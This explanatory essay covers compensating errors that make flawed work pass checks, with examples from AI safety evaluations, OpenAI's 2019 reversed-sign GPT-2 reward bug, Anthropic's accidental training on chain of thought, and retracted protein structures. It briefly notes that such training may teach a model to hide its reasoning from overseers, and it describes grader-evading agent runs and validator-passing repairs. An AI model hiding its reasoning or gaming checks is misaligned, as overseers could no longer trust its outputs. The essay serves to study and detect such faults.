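# Compensating errors that make flawed safety evaluations look correct

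## What compensating errors are and why checks miss them

Compensating errors are mistakes that offset one another, so the result looks right even though the work behind it went wrong. They occur in bookkeeping, physics and computer modelling. They also matter for safety evaluations of AI systems, which developers and outside assessors use to estimate how often a model does something harmful. These evaluations run through many stages of software before producing a number, and people tend to judge that number by comparing it with what they already believe.

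In an invented case, a developer puts 1,000 risky requests to a model, and it gives 80 harmful answers, of which 50 are insults and 30 are sets of instructions for making weapons. A fault in the logging software records 20 of the insults twice. A different fault in the export program drops very long answers, including 20 of the sets of weapons instructions. The exported record therefore holds 70 insults and 10 sets of weapons instructions. The total is still 80, which matches a tally an assistant kept by hand during the run, so the developer accepts the record.

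An engineer then notices the double logging and fixes it. The total drops to 60 and no longer matches the tally, so the fix looks like a mistake.

Compensating errors are two or more errors whose effects on a checked quantity offset each other, so that the check passes. The comparison with the tally is a sanity check, a test of whether an output looks right, for instance because it agrees with a known value or because a text reads fluently. The target quantity is whatever the developer wants the evaluation to measure. It may differ from the checked quantity, in which case errors that offset each other in the check can still distort the target.

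### One equation, two unknowns

Let *t* be the true value, *m* the measured value, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the amounts by which two errors shift the measurement. Then

*m* = *t* + *e*₁ + *e*₂

The check compares *m* with a reference value *r* and passes if they differ by no more than some tolerance *d*. When the reference is correct, *r* equals *t*, so the check passes exactly when *e*₁ + *e*₂ lies between −*d* and *d*. Only the sum of the errors matters, so the pair (0, 0) passes, and so do (20, −20) and (500, −500). On a graph with one error along each axis, the passing pairs fill an infinitely long strip around the line *e*₂ = −*e*₁. A stricter tolerance narrows the strip, but large errors that cancel still pass. Running the same check on more data only tests the same condition again.

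The reference can also be wrong. If the assistant had miscounted and written down 85, a check with zero tolerance would pass only records whose errors add up to 5, and it would fail a flawless record.

Finding two unknown errors takes a second equation that weights them differently from the first. A check that depends on *a*·*e*₁ + *b*·*e*₂, with *a* and *b* unequal, gives a line that crosses the original one at a single point. Counting only the weapons instructions would be enough. The double logging doesn't affect that count, but the export fault affects it fully, so the count is 10 in the record and 30 in the tally.

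Totals lose this information in real evaluations too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) studied gates, programs that check an AI agent's action before it takes effect, on a customer-service test called τ²-bench. A verifier inside the gates had a flaw in how it condensed evidence, which showed up when the retail tools returned long outputs. The researchers traced the flaw through step-by-step records of the episodes and concluded that they could not have located it from aggregate rates alone.

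### When the target itself comes out right

Whether the developer's 80 is correct depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the target quantity is the total number of harmful answers, the errors cancelled in that quantity, and a published figure of 80 would be true. If the developer cares about weapons instructions, the errors cancelled only in the quantity used in the check, and the evaluation understates the danger by two thirds.

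Even when the errors happen to cancel, they may not cancel for the next model. If it writes longer answers, the export program may drop 40 answers while the logger still duplicates 20. The errors offset each other under the conditions in which somebody validated the evaluation, and there is no reason for them to do so elsewhere. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, raised a related worry about models that officials use to judge proposed nuclear waste sites. Small errors in the inputs may not affect how well a model fits the historical record, yet still cause significant deviations over the much longer periods it has to predict. Oreskes and her colleagues also noted that two or more errors in a model's assumptions may cancel, and that there is often no way to know.

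The most famous accusation of compensating errors is George Berkeley's charge, in *The Analyst* (1734), that the calculus of Newton and Leibniz reached true results through a double mistake. His main case is finding the subtangent of the parabola *y*² = *px*, which is the distance along the axis from the point directly below the point of contact to the place where the tangent meets the axis. Let *x* grow by a small amount *dx*, and let the curve rise by *dy*. Leibniz's followers treated the short piece of curve as if it lay along the tangent and took the subtangent to be *y*·*dx*/*dy*. But the tangent rises slightly more than the curve, by *dy* + *z*, so their divisor was too small. They then calculated *dy* from the rule 2*y*·*dy* = *p*·*dx*, which omits the square of *dy* and so makes *dy* too large by *dy*²/2*y*. Berkeley showed that *z* also equals *dy*²/2*y*, so the two errors cancel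 and the subtangent is exactly right.

For example, if *p* = 1, *x* = 1, *y* = 1 and *dx* = 0.21, the curve rises to 1.1, so *dy* is 0.1, while the tangent rises by 0.105. The true subtangent is 0.21/0.105 = 2. Someone who only confuses the curve with the tangent divides 0.21 by 0.1 and gets 2.1. Someone who only uses the faulty rule takes *dy* to be 0.105, correctly adds *z* = 0.005, divides 0.21 by 0.11 and gets about 1.91. Someone who makes both mistakes divides 0.21 by 0.105 and gets the correct value, 2.

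Berkeley accepted the theorems. He objected that mathematicians who proceed this way arrive "though not at Science, yet at Truth", and that a true conclusion does not prove the premises that led to it.

Historians have since accused Berkeley of circular reasoning. His demonstration takes the tangent to the parabola from the Greek geometer Apollonius, and *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) objects that he therefore needs the answer to show that the errors cancel. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) repeats the objection, citing Andersen, and defends Leibniz's procedures as coherent. *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus* (2011) analyzes Berkeley's reasoning in mathematical detail. The objection seriously weakens Berkeley's argument as a new justification of the calculus. It weakens the argument less as a diagnosis,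 because showing that two errors offset requires another way of knowing the right value, and Apollonius supplied it. A better reply, which Berkeley half makes himself, is that the errors cancel for an increment of any size, "a Foot or a Yard long", and an offset that never fails starts to look like a sound method with a bad explanation. The developer's two software faults do not cancel this reliably.

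### Other ways to pass a check

"Compensating errors" is a standard term in bookkeeping textbooks. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another. A trial balance, whose essentials Luca Pacioli described in 1494, adds up the debit and credit balances and compares the totals. If a clerk overstates the debit for rent by £100 and, in an unrelated slip, understates the debit for wages by £100, the totals still agree even though both accounts are wrong.

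The trial balance also misses shared errors, which are easily confused with compensating errors. A shared error is present in both of two measurements, so they agree and are both wrong. For example, a clerk reads an invoice for £21 as £12 and enters £12 on both sides, so both columns are £9 short but still balance. The clerk made one mistake, and nothing offset it. In symbols, *m* = *t* + *s* and *r* = *t* + *s*, where *s* is the shared error, which disappears when the check subtracts one measurement from the other. A correct reference, such as the supplier's own copy of the invoice, exposes a shared error at once, whereas a measurement with compensating errors agrees even with a correct reference.

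Compensating errors also differ from a single unnoticed error, which has nothing to offset it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an agent benchmark whose grader read state left by the reference solution. Of 4,320 episodes, 1,244 passed only because of this defect and none failed because of it, which raised the pass rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Because all the errors were in the same direction, correctly grading a modest sample of episodes would have revealed the inflation.

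*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports several errors of this kind on public leaderboards. On one, a general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so only 51% of its episodes were graded and the software stored the rest as failures. Grading those episodes raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 on the tasks in question and closed a 13-point gap to a specialised rival. The same leaderboard listed a cost of $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99, and both figures look reasonable. These errors went unnoticed because the only check was whether a number fell in the range a reader expects. Liu found them by recomputing the scores from lower-level records. Compensating errors can go undetected even when a result is compared with the exact right answer, which is a much stricter check.

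Finally, someone may reach a true conclusion on inadequate evidence without any errors offsetting each other. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained an error in the reasoning. The researchers note that a model may reach the right answer this way through a memorised item, a lucky guess, or "an error whose effect cancels". Only the last is a compensating error, and the labels don't distinguish between these cases, so at most 24 of the solutions contain one.

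### Chance, common cause and adjustment

The logging fault and the export fault in the developer's pipeline were unrelated. They offset each other by chance, which requires two faults of opposite sign and about equal size.

Errors that share a cause can cancel out without a coincidence. Suppose a program misclassifies some weapons instructions as insults. Each mistake lowers the weapons count by one and raises the insults count by one, so the total stays the same. The cancellation is exactly as likely as the single fault that causes it. The two reversed signs in OpenAI's 2019 preference training also had a common cause.

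The third origin is adjustment. A person or a program keeps changing the pipeline until the output looks right, and one of the changes offsets an error instead of removing it. The crudest version is what bookkeepers call a plug, an entry with no supporting record that forces the totals to agree. Most adjustment is more innocent. Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how it happens among physicists. They compare their result with accepted theory, look for a bug if the two disagree, probably find one, and keep searching and fixing until the agreement is acceptable. Barlow argues that they should stop when they honestly believe they have accounted for all the substantial biases, not when the result agrees with theory.

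Every fix in that procedure may correct a real error. Suppose an analysis contains three errors, of +20, +20 and −20, so its result is 20 too high. The physicist finds and repairs one of the positive errors. The result now agrees with theory, so the physicist stops searching, leaving a +20 error and a −20 error in place.

Experimental evidence suggests that people search in this lopsided way. In *There Must Be an Error Here!*, Ferman and Finamor gave a coding task to applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants who overlooked missing values in the data got a wrong result, and the experimenters randomised whether it looked expected or surprising. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when the result looked surprising. The gap is not huge, but it can affect a long analysis many times. *Measurement of Ωm, ΩΛ from a blind analysis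 of Type Ia supernovae*, a cosmology paper, cites the same asymmetry as its reason for hiding results from the analysts, saying they are more likely to find errors that cause disagreement than errors with the opposite effect.

Modellers openly adjust their models to fit data and call this calibration. Some hydrologists split their data, tune the model on one part and use the other to verify it. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model typically fits the second part poorly, so the modellers tune it again, and the verification becomes more calibration. More than one set of assumptions can produce the same output, so a good fit doesn't show which set is right. The same problem arises with the plutonium data. Spreadsheet users do something similar, but less formally. *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems* (2008) describes debugging that continues until some change reduces the perceived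 inaccuracy to an acceptable level.

Software can run the same loop unsupervised. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026), an industrial report on AI agents that build data-integration pipelines, describes a validator that rejected correct definitions. It also accepted a numeric error code in decimal form, which the engine rejected later, and only when that step ran. During development, changing the pipeline to resolve every validator message damaged correct steps. In each of those cases, the validator wrongly rejected a correct step, the repair made the step wrong, and the check then passed because the two errors compensated for each other.

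### How much adjustment matters

In a toy example, a pipeline has two stages, each with an independent 10% chance of containing an error. All errors are the same size, each is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the check catches any result that is off by at least the size of one error.

| State of the two stages | Probability | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.81 | passes |
| One error | 0.18 | fails |
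| Two errors, same sign | 0.005 | fails |
| Two errors, opposite signs | 0.005 | passes |

So 81.5% of results pass immediately, and 0.6% of those (0.005/0.815) contain a cancelling pair of errors. The check is good, because passing it raises the chance that a result is free of errors from 81% to 99.4%.

The remaining 18.5% of results fail. Suppose analysts trace 70% of these failures to their source and fix them properly. They handle the other 30% with a counter-adjustment, a change that brings the output back to the expected value but leaves the original error in place. All the results now pass. The counter-adjusted results make up 0.3 × 0.185 = 0.0555 of the total, and the chance pairs add 0.005, so about 6% of accepted results contain offsetting errors. That is about ten times the share before the adjustments, although the check itself has not changed.

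If the analysts counter-adjusted every failure, the share would reach 19%, the same as the share of results that contained an error before anyone ran the check. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* maintains that agreement with earlier measurements or theory contains no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. This is true when people adjust until they get agreement, but it is too strong as a general claim, because an untouched result that passes at the first attempt deserves some trust. Most real work falls between these two cases, and an outsider who sees only the final pass cannot tell where.

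Errors can also cancel by chance more often than the 0.6% figure for two stages suggests, because evaluations of AI agents have many stages. With ten such stages, about 22% of the results that pass immediately would contain errors that cancel. That figure is probably too high for a real ten-stage pipeline, because real errors vary in size and cancel less exactly.

Analysts can guard against adjusting a result toward the answer they want by hiding the answer until the analysis is finished. The lecture slides *Blind Analyses* describe how the physicist Dunnington did this around 1932 when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Dunnington used a nominal 340 degrees for one angle in the formula, and measured and entered the true angle only after completing the analysis. Dunnington warned that an experimenter can otherwise seek out the corrections "which shift the results in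 the desired direction". Barlow describes the modern equivalent, in which analysts add an unknown offset to the result while they work.

Blinding hides the number that people might adjust towards. It does not address pairs of errors that arise by chance or from a common cause, and it comes too late for a pipeline that people have already tuned. Ablation can detect errors in these cases. It involves removing, replacing or correcting one part of a pipeline to see how the result changes. The engineer who repaired the logger and saw the result fall from 80 to 60 had unknowingly performed an ablation. Redundant measurement, which measures the same system by a second method that does not share the original's errors, can also detect them. A separate hand count of the weapons instructions would have provided such a measurement.

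## Two reversed signs in OpenAI's 2019 preference training

In 2019 OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. One training run produced a model that wrote sexually explicit text however innocent the passage was. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) traced the result to a refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing what it does. The refactor had reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards whatever people liked least. That error alone would usually have produced gibberish, which anyone would recognise as a bug. But the refactor had also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the text natural, so the model wrote well-formed text of the kind its raters had been told to rate lowest.

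### The training objective

GPT-2 took an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and added 24 more. Human labellers saw four continuations and picked the happiest. They had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive.

A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation a score *r*. It takes the chance that a labeller picks a continuation to be exp(*r*) for that continuation divided by the sum of exp(*r*) over all four. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Explicit text loses these comparisons, so it ends up with a very low score. (Signs are easy to get wrong even on paper. Ziegler and colleagues print the logarithm of this probability as a "loss", a quantity that training minimises, but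 a loss would need a minus sign in front. Their reward models learned in the right direction, so the slip is presumably confined to the page.)

Maximising *r* alone goes badly, because the reward model has only seen ordinary text and its scores mean little elsewhere. Without a penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore trained it on a modified reward:

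*R* = *r* − β·log(π/ρ)

ρ is the probability that the original model gives to a continuation, and π is the probability under the model in training, called the policy. The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's own text is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities differ more, and the weight β sets how strongly training penalises it. The labellers judged only style, and the researchers wrote that they "rely on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality".

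The best possible policy has a simple form. Let *Z* be the sum of ρ·exp(*r*/β) over all continuations, and let π* = ρ·exp(*r*/β)/*Z*, which is a proper probability distribution. Substituting this into the average of *R* gives

average *R* = β·log *Z* − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. Training thus multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by exp(*r*/β). If *r* changes sign and the penalty does not change, the optimum becomes proportional to ρ·exp(−*r*/β). This still includes the factor ρ, so text that the original model would almost never write remains very rare.

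An invented example with β = 1 and only four possible continuations shows the size of the effect:

| Continuation | Score *r* | Original model | Trained as intended | Trained with *r* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3 | 20% | 84% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 0 | 79% | 16% | 16% |
| Explicit | −6 | 1% | 0.0005% | 83% |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Both trained models write gibberish about five times less often than the original did. Someone who measured only coherence could not tell them apart.

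### Four combinations of signs

Reversing the penalty rewards the policy for moving away from ρ. The objective becomes convex in π, so it is maximized by putting all the probability on the single continuation with the highest value of *r* − β·log ρ. In the example, that is the gibberish, which scores 13.8 against 4.6 for the cheerful text. If *r* is reversed as well, the explicit text scores 10.6 and gibberish still scores highest. Real gibberish is far less probable than one in a million, so its lead would be larger.

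| Learned reward *r* | KL term | What training favours | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | ρ·exp(*r*/β) | fluent and cheerful, as intended |
| correct | reversed | highest *r* − β·log ρ | incoherent |
| reversed | reversed | highest −*r* − β·log ρ | incoherent |
| reversed | correct | ρ·exp(−*r*/β) | fluent and harmful |

Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped both signs, which taken literally is the table's third row, but the model they describe belongs in the fourth. They also write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, which isn't true of flipping *r* alone. Both statements make sense if "the reward" means the whole of *R*, including the penalty. Negating *R* gives the third row, and negating the KL term again restores the penalty and gives the fourth. This is a reconstruction, since the paper does not include the faulty code and other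 edits could have had the same result.

A refactor might do this because the correct sign depends on where the penalty appears. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives both conventions, subtracting the KL term when it is part of the reward, which training maximises, and adding it when it is part of the loss. A programmer must therefore change the sign when moving the term from one to the other, but not otherwise. A reversed sign also led to the retraction of five papers on protein structures.

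*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a popular retelling by a forum user called Writer, attributes the incident to a single minus sign. A minus sign in front of *r* alone would have produced the same model without any compensating error. The incident counts as a case of compensating errors only because the researchers themselves report a second reversal, without which they would have expected gibberish.

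### What the second reversal hid

According to the reconstruction above, the refactor reversed the sign of the KL term twice and the sign of *r* once. The two reversals of the KL term cancelled, and the text stayed coherent because coherence depends mainly on that term. What the text was about depended on *r*, which stayed reversed. The second error therefore prevented the incoherence that would have revealed the first, but left the harm in place. One refactor caused both errors, so no coincidence was needed for them to occur together.

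The monitoring metrics could have looked healthy too. For the sentiment task, the team normally adjusted the penalty weight β automatically to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats, raising β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was too high. If only the penalty is reversed, raising β pushes the policy further from the original model, so β and the divergence visibly keep growing. A second reversal restores the penalty, so the controller works normally and the divergence settles at its target. The logged reward may also climb as usual if the software logs the reversed version, because training maximises that version.

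Fixing either error alone would have made the output look worse. Removing only the extra reversal of the KL term would give the result in the third row of the table, and removing only the reversal of *R* would give the result in the second. Both results are gibberish, so either fix would have looked like a mistake, as fixing the double logging did in the invented evaluation above.

Checks of fluency would have missed the reversed signs, and perhaps the automatic measurements would have too, but anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem. A reversed reward for something less conspicuous, such as accuracy, could go unnoticed for longer. Ziegler and colleagues had to compare 30 of the original model's news summaries with the articles by hand to learn that only 6 were accurate.

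*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a hedge that limits how far an imperfect reward can move the policy, and adds that "it does not repair the proxy itself". The penalty was also never meant to detect a bad reward. Some recent large training runs omit the penalty, so they have no second sign to reverse in this way, but their rewards can still be wrong.

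### How the team found out, and the cord it proposed

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only once the run had finished. They proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training process that was going wrong. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), its announcement of the work, repeats the proposal and mentions that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model generated a sample. A labeller with a cord could therefore have stopped the run fairly early.

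The cord would have let labellers report that all four continuations were appalling. The labelling task only let them pick one of the four, so when all were explicit, their answer was still recorded as a preference for one of them. Worse, if the team was retraining the reward model during the run, honest labels would have kept training it to give explicit text a low score, and the reversed sign would have made the language model write more of whatever scored low.

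But a cord only helps if labellers see what the current model writes. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models "offline", with labels collected only on the original model's text, and found that this worked about as well for the style tasks. In an offline run, no labeller would have seen the current model's text and known to pull the cord.

In the online runs, the pipeline already collected data that could have triggered an automatic alarm. To estimate how often the trained model beat the original, it sent labellers two continuations from each model at a constant rate. In the final evaluation of a correctly trained sentiment model, labellers preferred its text 88% of the time. A model trained towards explicit text should lose nearly every comparison, so a rule that halted training when the win rate fell well below half would have worked even while everyone was asleep.

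### Cheap tests for signs

A programmer can catch this bug before training starts by testing each term of *R* separately:

- Hold π/ρ fixed and raise *r* by 1. *R* should rise by 1.
- Hold *r* fixed and raise log(π/ρ) by 1. *R* should fall by β.

If the reconstruction above is right, the faulty code fails the first test and passes the second. A programmer who tested only the penalty would have approved the code, perhaps having chosen that test because gibberish is the familiar failure.

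Another test compares two fixed examples, a cheerful continuation and an explicit one. The programmer sets π equal to ρ so that the penalty vanishes, then checks that the cheerful one gets the higher *R*. The test has to use the value that the training algorithm receives. The reward model probably ranked the two correctly all along, so a test of its output would have passed.

The team also had what it needed for a quick test. In one experiment it replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and used the classifier's score for positive sentiment as a known reward. A short run on that task after each refactor would have shown sentiment falling. The test needs to use the classifier's own score, because the reward reported during training can mislead even when all the signs are right. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps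 while accuracy fell.

When the penalty is part of the loss, checking its value is not enough, because training follows the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters alter the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a penalty can have the right value and a useless gradient. The obvious estimate of the KL divergence is log(π/ρ) on text sampled from the policy, and its average equals the true divergence. But differentiating it gives the gradient of log π, which always averages to zero over the policy's own text because the probabilities must still add up to 1 when the parameters change. The divergence displayed during training is therefore correct even though the penalty adds only noise.

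Half the square of log(π/ρ) is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average. A test that checked only values would reject this version, which works, and accept the one with the zero gradient, which doesn't. A better test sets *r* to zero, starts the policy some distance from ρ and checks that training brings it back. In Tang and Munos's small-scale experiments, the divergence grew with the zero-gradient version. They warn that similar mistakes may affect widely used open-source training libraries.

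### A reward fault disclosed in 2026

Laboratories still find faults in their reward code. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Several misconfigurations had caused this. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the fault exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models.

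No errors cancelled here, but the fault resembles the 2019 bug in that it could damage the evidence people would use to find other faults, since overseers read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The size of the damage is unclear. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that other features of Anthropic's training have done more than these accidents to make the written reasoning less revealing.

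Redwood suggests two tests that each take about as little effort as a sign test. The first is to read 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of examples have the fault, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,000, so a reader who knows what to look for would almost certainly find it. The same sample would almost certainly miss an earlier fault that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The second test is to change only the chain of thought in an episode and check whether the reward changes, which software can do at scale.

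Anthropic's response was larger. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and began requiring rewards to follow an agreed specification. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

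## Five retracted papers on protein structures

In December 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, and five colleagues retracted three papers from *Science*. Two more retractions followed in other journals. The five papers, published between 2001 and 2005, described the shapes of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that move lipids and drugs across the cell membrane. Other scientists had cited them 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

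The group's own software had reversed a sign in the X-ray data. *And the second shall be first* (Petsko, 2007) quotes the retraction notice, in which Chang wrote that the MsbA structures were "incorrect in both the hand of the structure and the topology". The hand distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, and the topology is the order in which the protein chain connects its parts. Chang added that a fitting method using several copies of the molecule had "still allowed us to obtain reasonable refinement values for the wrong structures".

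### From X-ray spots to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape, often with many coiled stretches called helices. To find the shape, crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein and shine X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the X-rays into thousands of waves, each of which makes a spot on a detector. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude of its wave, but the detector does not record the phase, which is where the peaks of the wave fall. Adding up all the waves with the right amplitudes and phases gives a map of the electrons in the crystal. The crystallographer builds a model of the chain into this map. In a step called refinement, a program then shifts the atoms until the amplitudes calculated from the model match the measured ones as closely as possible.

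Chang's group got the missing phases by soaking osmium, mercury or arsenic compounds into the crystals. The spots come in pairs on opposite sides of the diffraction pattern, and the two spots in each pair are normally almost equally bright. Heavy atoms scatter X-rays with a slight delay, which makes the brightness unequal. The gap between the two spots' amplitudes is called the anomalous difference. A program can use many of these differences to locate the heavy atoms, and then use their positions to work out the phases.

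A one-dimensional crystal shows what happens if the sign of the difference is wrong. An ordinary atom with scattering strength 1 sits at the start of each repeating unit, and a heavy atom with strength *f* sits a fraction *x* of the way along. The two spots in the first pair have brightnesses |1 + *f*·exp(2π*ix*)|² and |1 + *f*·exp(−2π*ix*)|². Without the delay, *f* is 2, and with it, *f* is 2 + *i*.

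| Heavy atom | First spot | Opposite spot |
|---|---|---|
| at ¼, no delay | 5 | 5 |
| at ¼, with delay | 4 | 8 |
| at ¾ (the mirror image), with delay | 8 | 4 |

Swapping the values of the two spots turns the data for one arrangement into the data for its mirror image. This also holds in three dimensions. Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that Chang's program made this swap by storing each spot's value under its partner's label when it converted brightness into amplitude.

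### The second reversal

The reversed sign alone would have made the map unreadable, as would mirrored heavy-atom positions alone. But the search for the heavy atoms uses only the sizes of the differences, so it always leaves two mirror-image sets of positions. Crystallographers try both and keep the one that gives a readable map. With the sign reversed, that is the mirrored set. The two reversals together produce a clear map of the protein's mirror image, much as the second reversed sign at OpenAI kept GPT-2's text fluent. Here the second reversal came from following normal procedure, so it was almost bound to happen.

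Jeffrey tested this by reversing the sign in data from two other proteins. On one measure of map quality, the best map of the first protein scored 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. For the second protein, the scores were 64.8% and 64.3%. The reversed data also passed a consistency test, because a map calculated from them showed heavy atoms exactly where the mirrored solution had put them.

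The two maps can be told apart by their helices. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, which form right-handed helices, but a mirrored map shows left-handed ones. How easily this can be seen depends on the resolution, the size of the finest detail in the map, measured in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Jeffrey's first protein had a resolution of 1.8 Å, where the error would be hard to miss. In the second protein, the direction of the helices was still visible at 3.8 Å but very difficult to detect at 4.5 Å, the resolution of Chang's first MsbA structure. A helix rises about 5.4 Å per turn, so at 4.5 Å it looks much like a plain cylinder, which has the same shape when mirrored.

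### R values and extra copies

Chang's group built a normal protein into the mirrored map. Gaps in the map also led them to connect the helices in the wrong order, so almost every atom was in the wrong place. The standard check for such a failure is the R value. If *F*ₒ is a measured amplitude and *F*꜀ is the amplitude the model predicts, then

R = Σ|*F*ₒ − *F*꜀| / Σ*F*ₒ

Measured amplitudes of 10, 20 and 30 and predictions of 12, 17 and 30 give an R of 5/60, or about 8%. Atoms placed at random give about 59%. Because refinement adjusts the model to lower R, crystallographers also set aside some spots that refinement never uses and calculate R separately on those. This free R value should stay high if the model fits only the data used in refinement.

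For the first MsbA structure, R was 38% and free R was 45%. Jeffrey compared the free R with those of other structures at 4.0 to 4.5 Å resolution in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such models. They averaged 33% and ranged from 22% to 45%, so the MsbA value was at the top of the range. Chang and his co-author on the first paper, Christopher Roth, attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. They then refined 16 copies of the model at once, each free to take a slightly different position, which brought R down to 27% and free R to 38%.

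| Retracted structure | Resolution | One copy: R / free R | Several copies: R / free R | Corrected structure: R / free R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* (2001) | 4.5 Å | 38 / 45% | 27 / 38% | 28 / 31% |
| MsbA, *V. cholerae* (2003) | 3.8 Å | 38 / 41% | 24 / 33% | – |
| EmrE alone (2004) | 3.8 Å | – | 32 / 35% | 34 / 36% |
| MsbA, *S. typhimurium* (2005) | 4.2 Å | – | 28 / 33% | 34 / 36% |
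| EmrE with a bound molecule (2005) | 3.7 Å | – | 28 / 35% | 33 / 36% |

In three of the four pairs that Jeffrey compares, the wrong structure has a lower free R than the right one, so anyone choosing by free R alone would have picked the wrong one. The gap between R and free R is a better guide because it is larger for the wrong structure in all four pairs, though only narrowly for EmrE (3 points against 2).

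The extra copies should not have lowered free R, and Jeffrey gives several reasons why they did. Part of the improvement was real, because sixteen copies spread the atoms out, and a blurred model fits better than a sharp one if the sharp one is wrong. Chang and Roth interpreted the spread as movement in the crystal. The spots they had set aside for the test were also not fully independent of the fitted ones. The repeating unit of the *E. coli* crystal contained eight near-identical molecules, which create relationships between spots, so choosing the test spots at random let information leak into the test. Finally, for the *V. cholerae* and EmrE structures, the group left out the weakest spots. Doing the same with the corrected *E. coli* structure lowers free R from 31% to 28% and discards about a third of the data.

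Jeffrey suspects the group cared more about getting free R into a publishable range than about how well the model matched the map. In effect, the extra copies compensated for the wrong sign by improving free R, but they didn't correct it.

### How a flexible fit absorbs an error

Any flexible fitting step can hide an error in the data. Suppose an earlier fault has added an error to *n* data points, and an analyst fits them by least squares, using a linear model with *k* adjustable parameters. The fit absorbs the part of the error that the model can reproduce, and only the rest shows up as misfit. If the pattern of the error is unrelated to the model, the share of its squared size that remains visible is on average 1 − *k*/*n*. With 100 data points, that share is 90% for a model with 10 parameters and 10% for a model with 90.

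Refining 16 copies multiplies the number of parameters by 16 while the data stay the same, and at 4.5 Å there were already few data for each parameter. Protein refinement isn't linear, and rules about bond lengths restrict it, so the formula doesn't give the actual amount absorbed. It does show why a good fit is weak evidence when the fit has a lot of freedom. The same is true when physicists tune nuclear data to reproduce an experiment.

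The number of parameters can still be a misleading guide to how much error they can hide. A single yes-or-no choice between two mirror-image sets of heavy atoms compensated completely for the reversed sign, while the 16 copies compensated for only part of the damage that followed. Mirroring alone doesn't change R, because a fully mirrored protein predicts the same amplitudes once the members of each pair are averaged. R was high only because the group had put normal amino acids into a mirrored map.

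### Structures that seemed to agree, and doubts about them

By the end of 2005 the group had published MsbA structures from three species of bacteria, and two structures of the unrelated protein EmrE. Each structure had its own heavy-atom data, so together they seemed to confirm the method repeatedly. But the group had used the same in-house software for all of them, so the software's error affected every structure and could not make them disagree. Jeffrey also finds that the earlier models evidently biased how the group read the later maps. Chang told Gawrylewski that the software had seemed as trustworthy at the time as a social security number.

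According to Gawrylewski, Chang traced both the mirror image and the misplaced ends of the strands to ten lines of code. The retraction notice instead attributes the wrong topology to the low resolution and the breaks in the map, so fixing the code would not have been enough to repair the published models.

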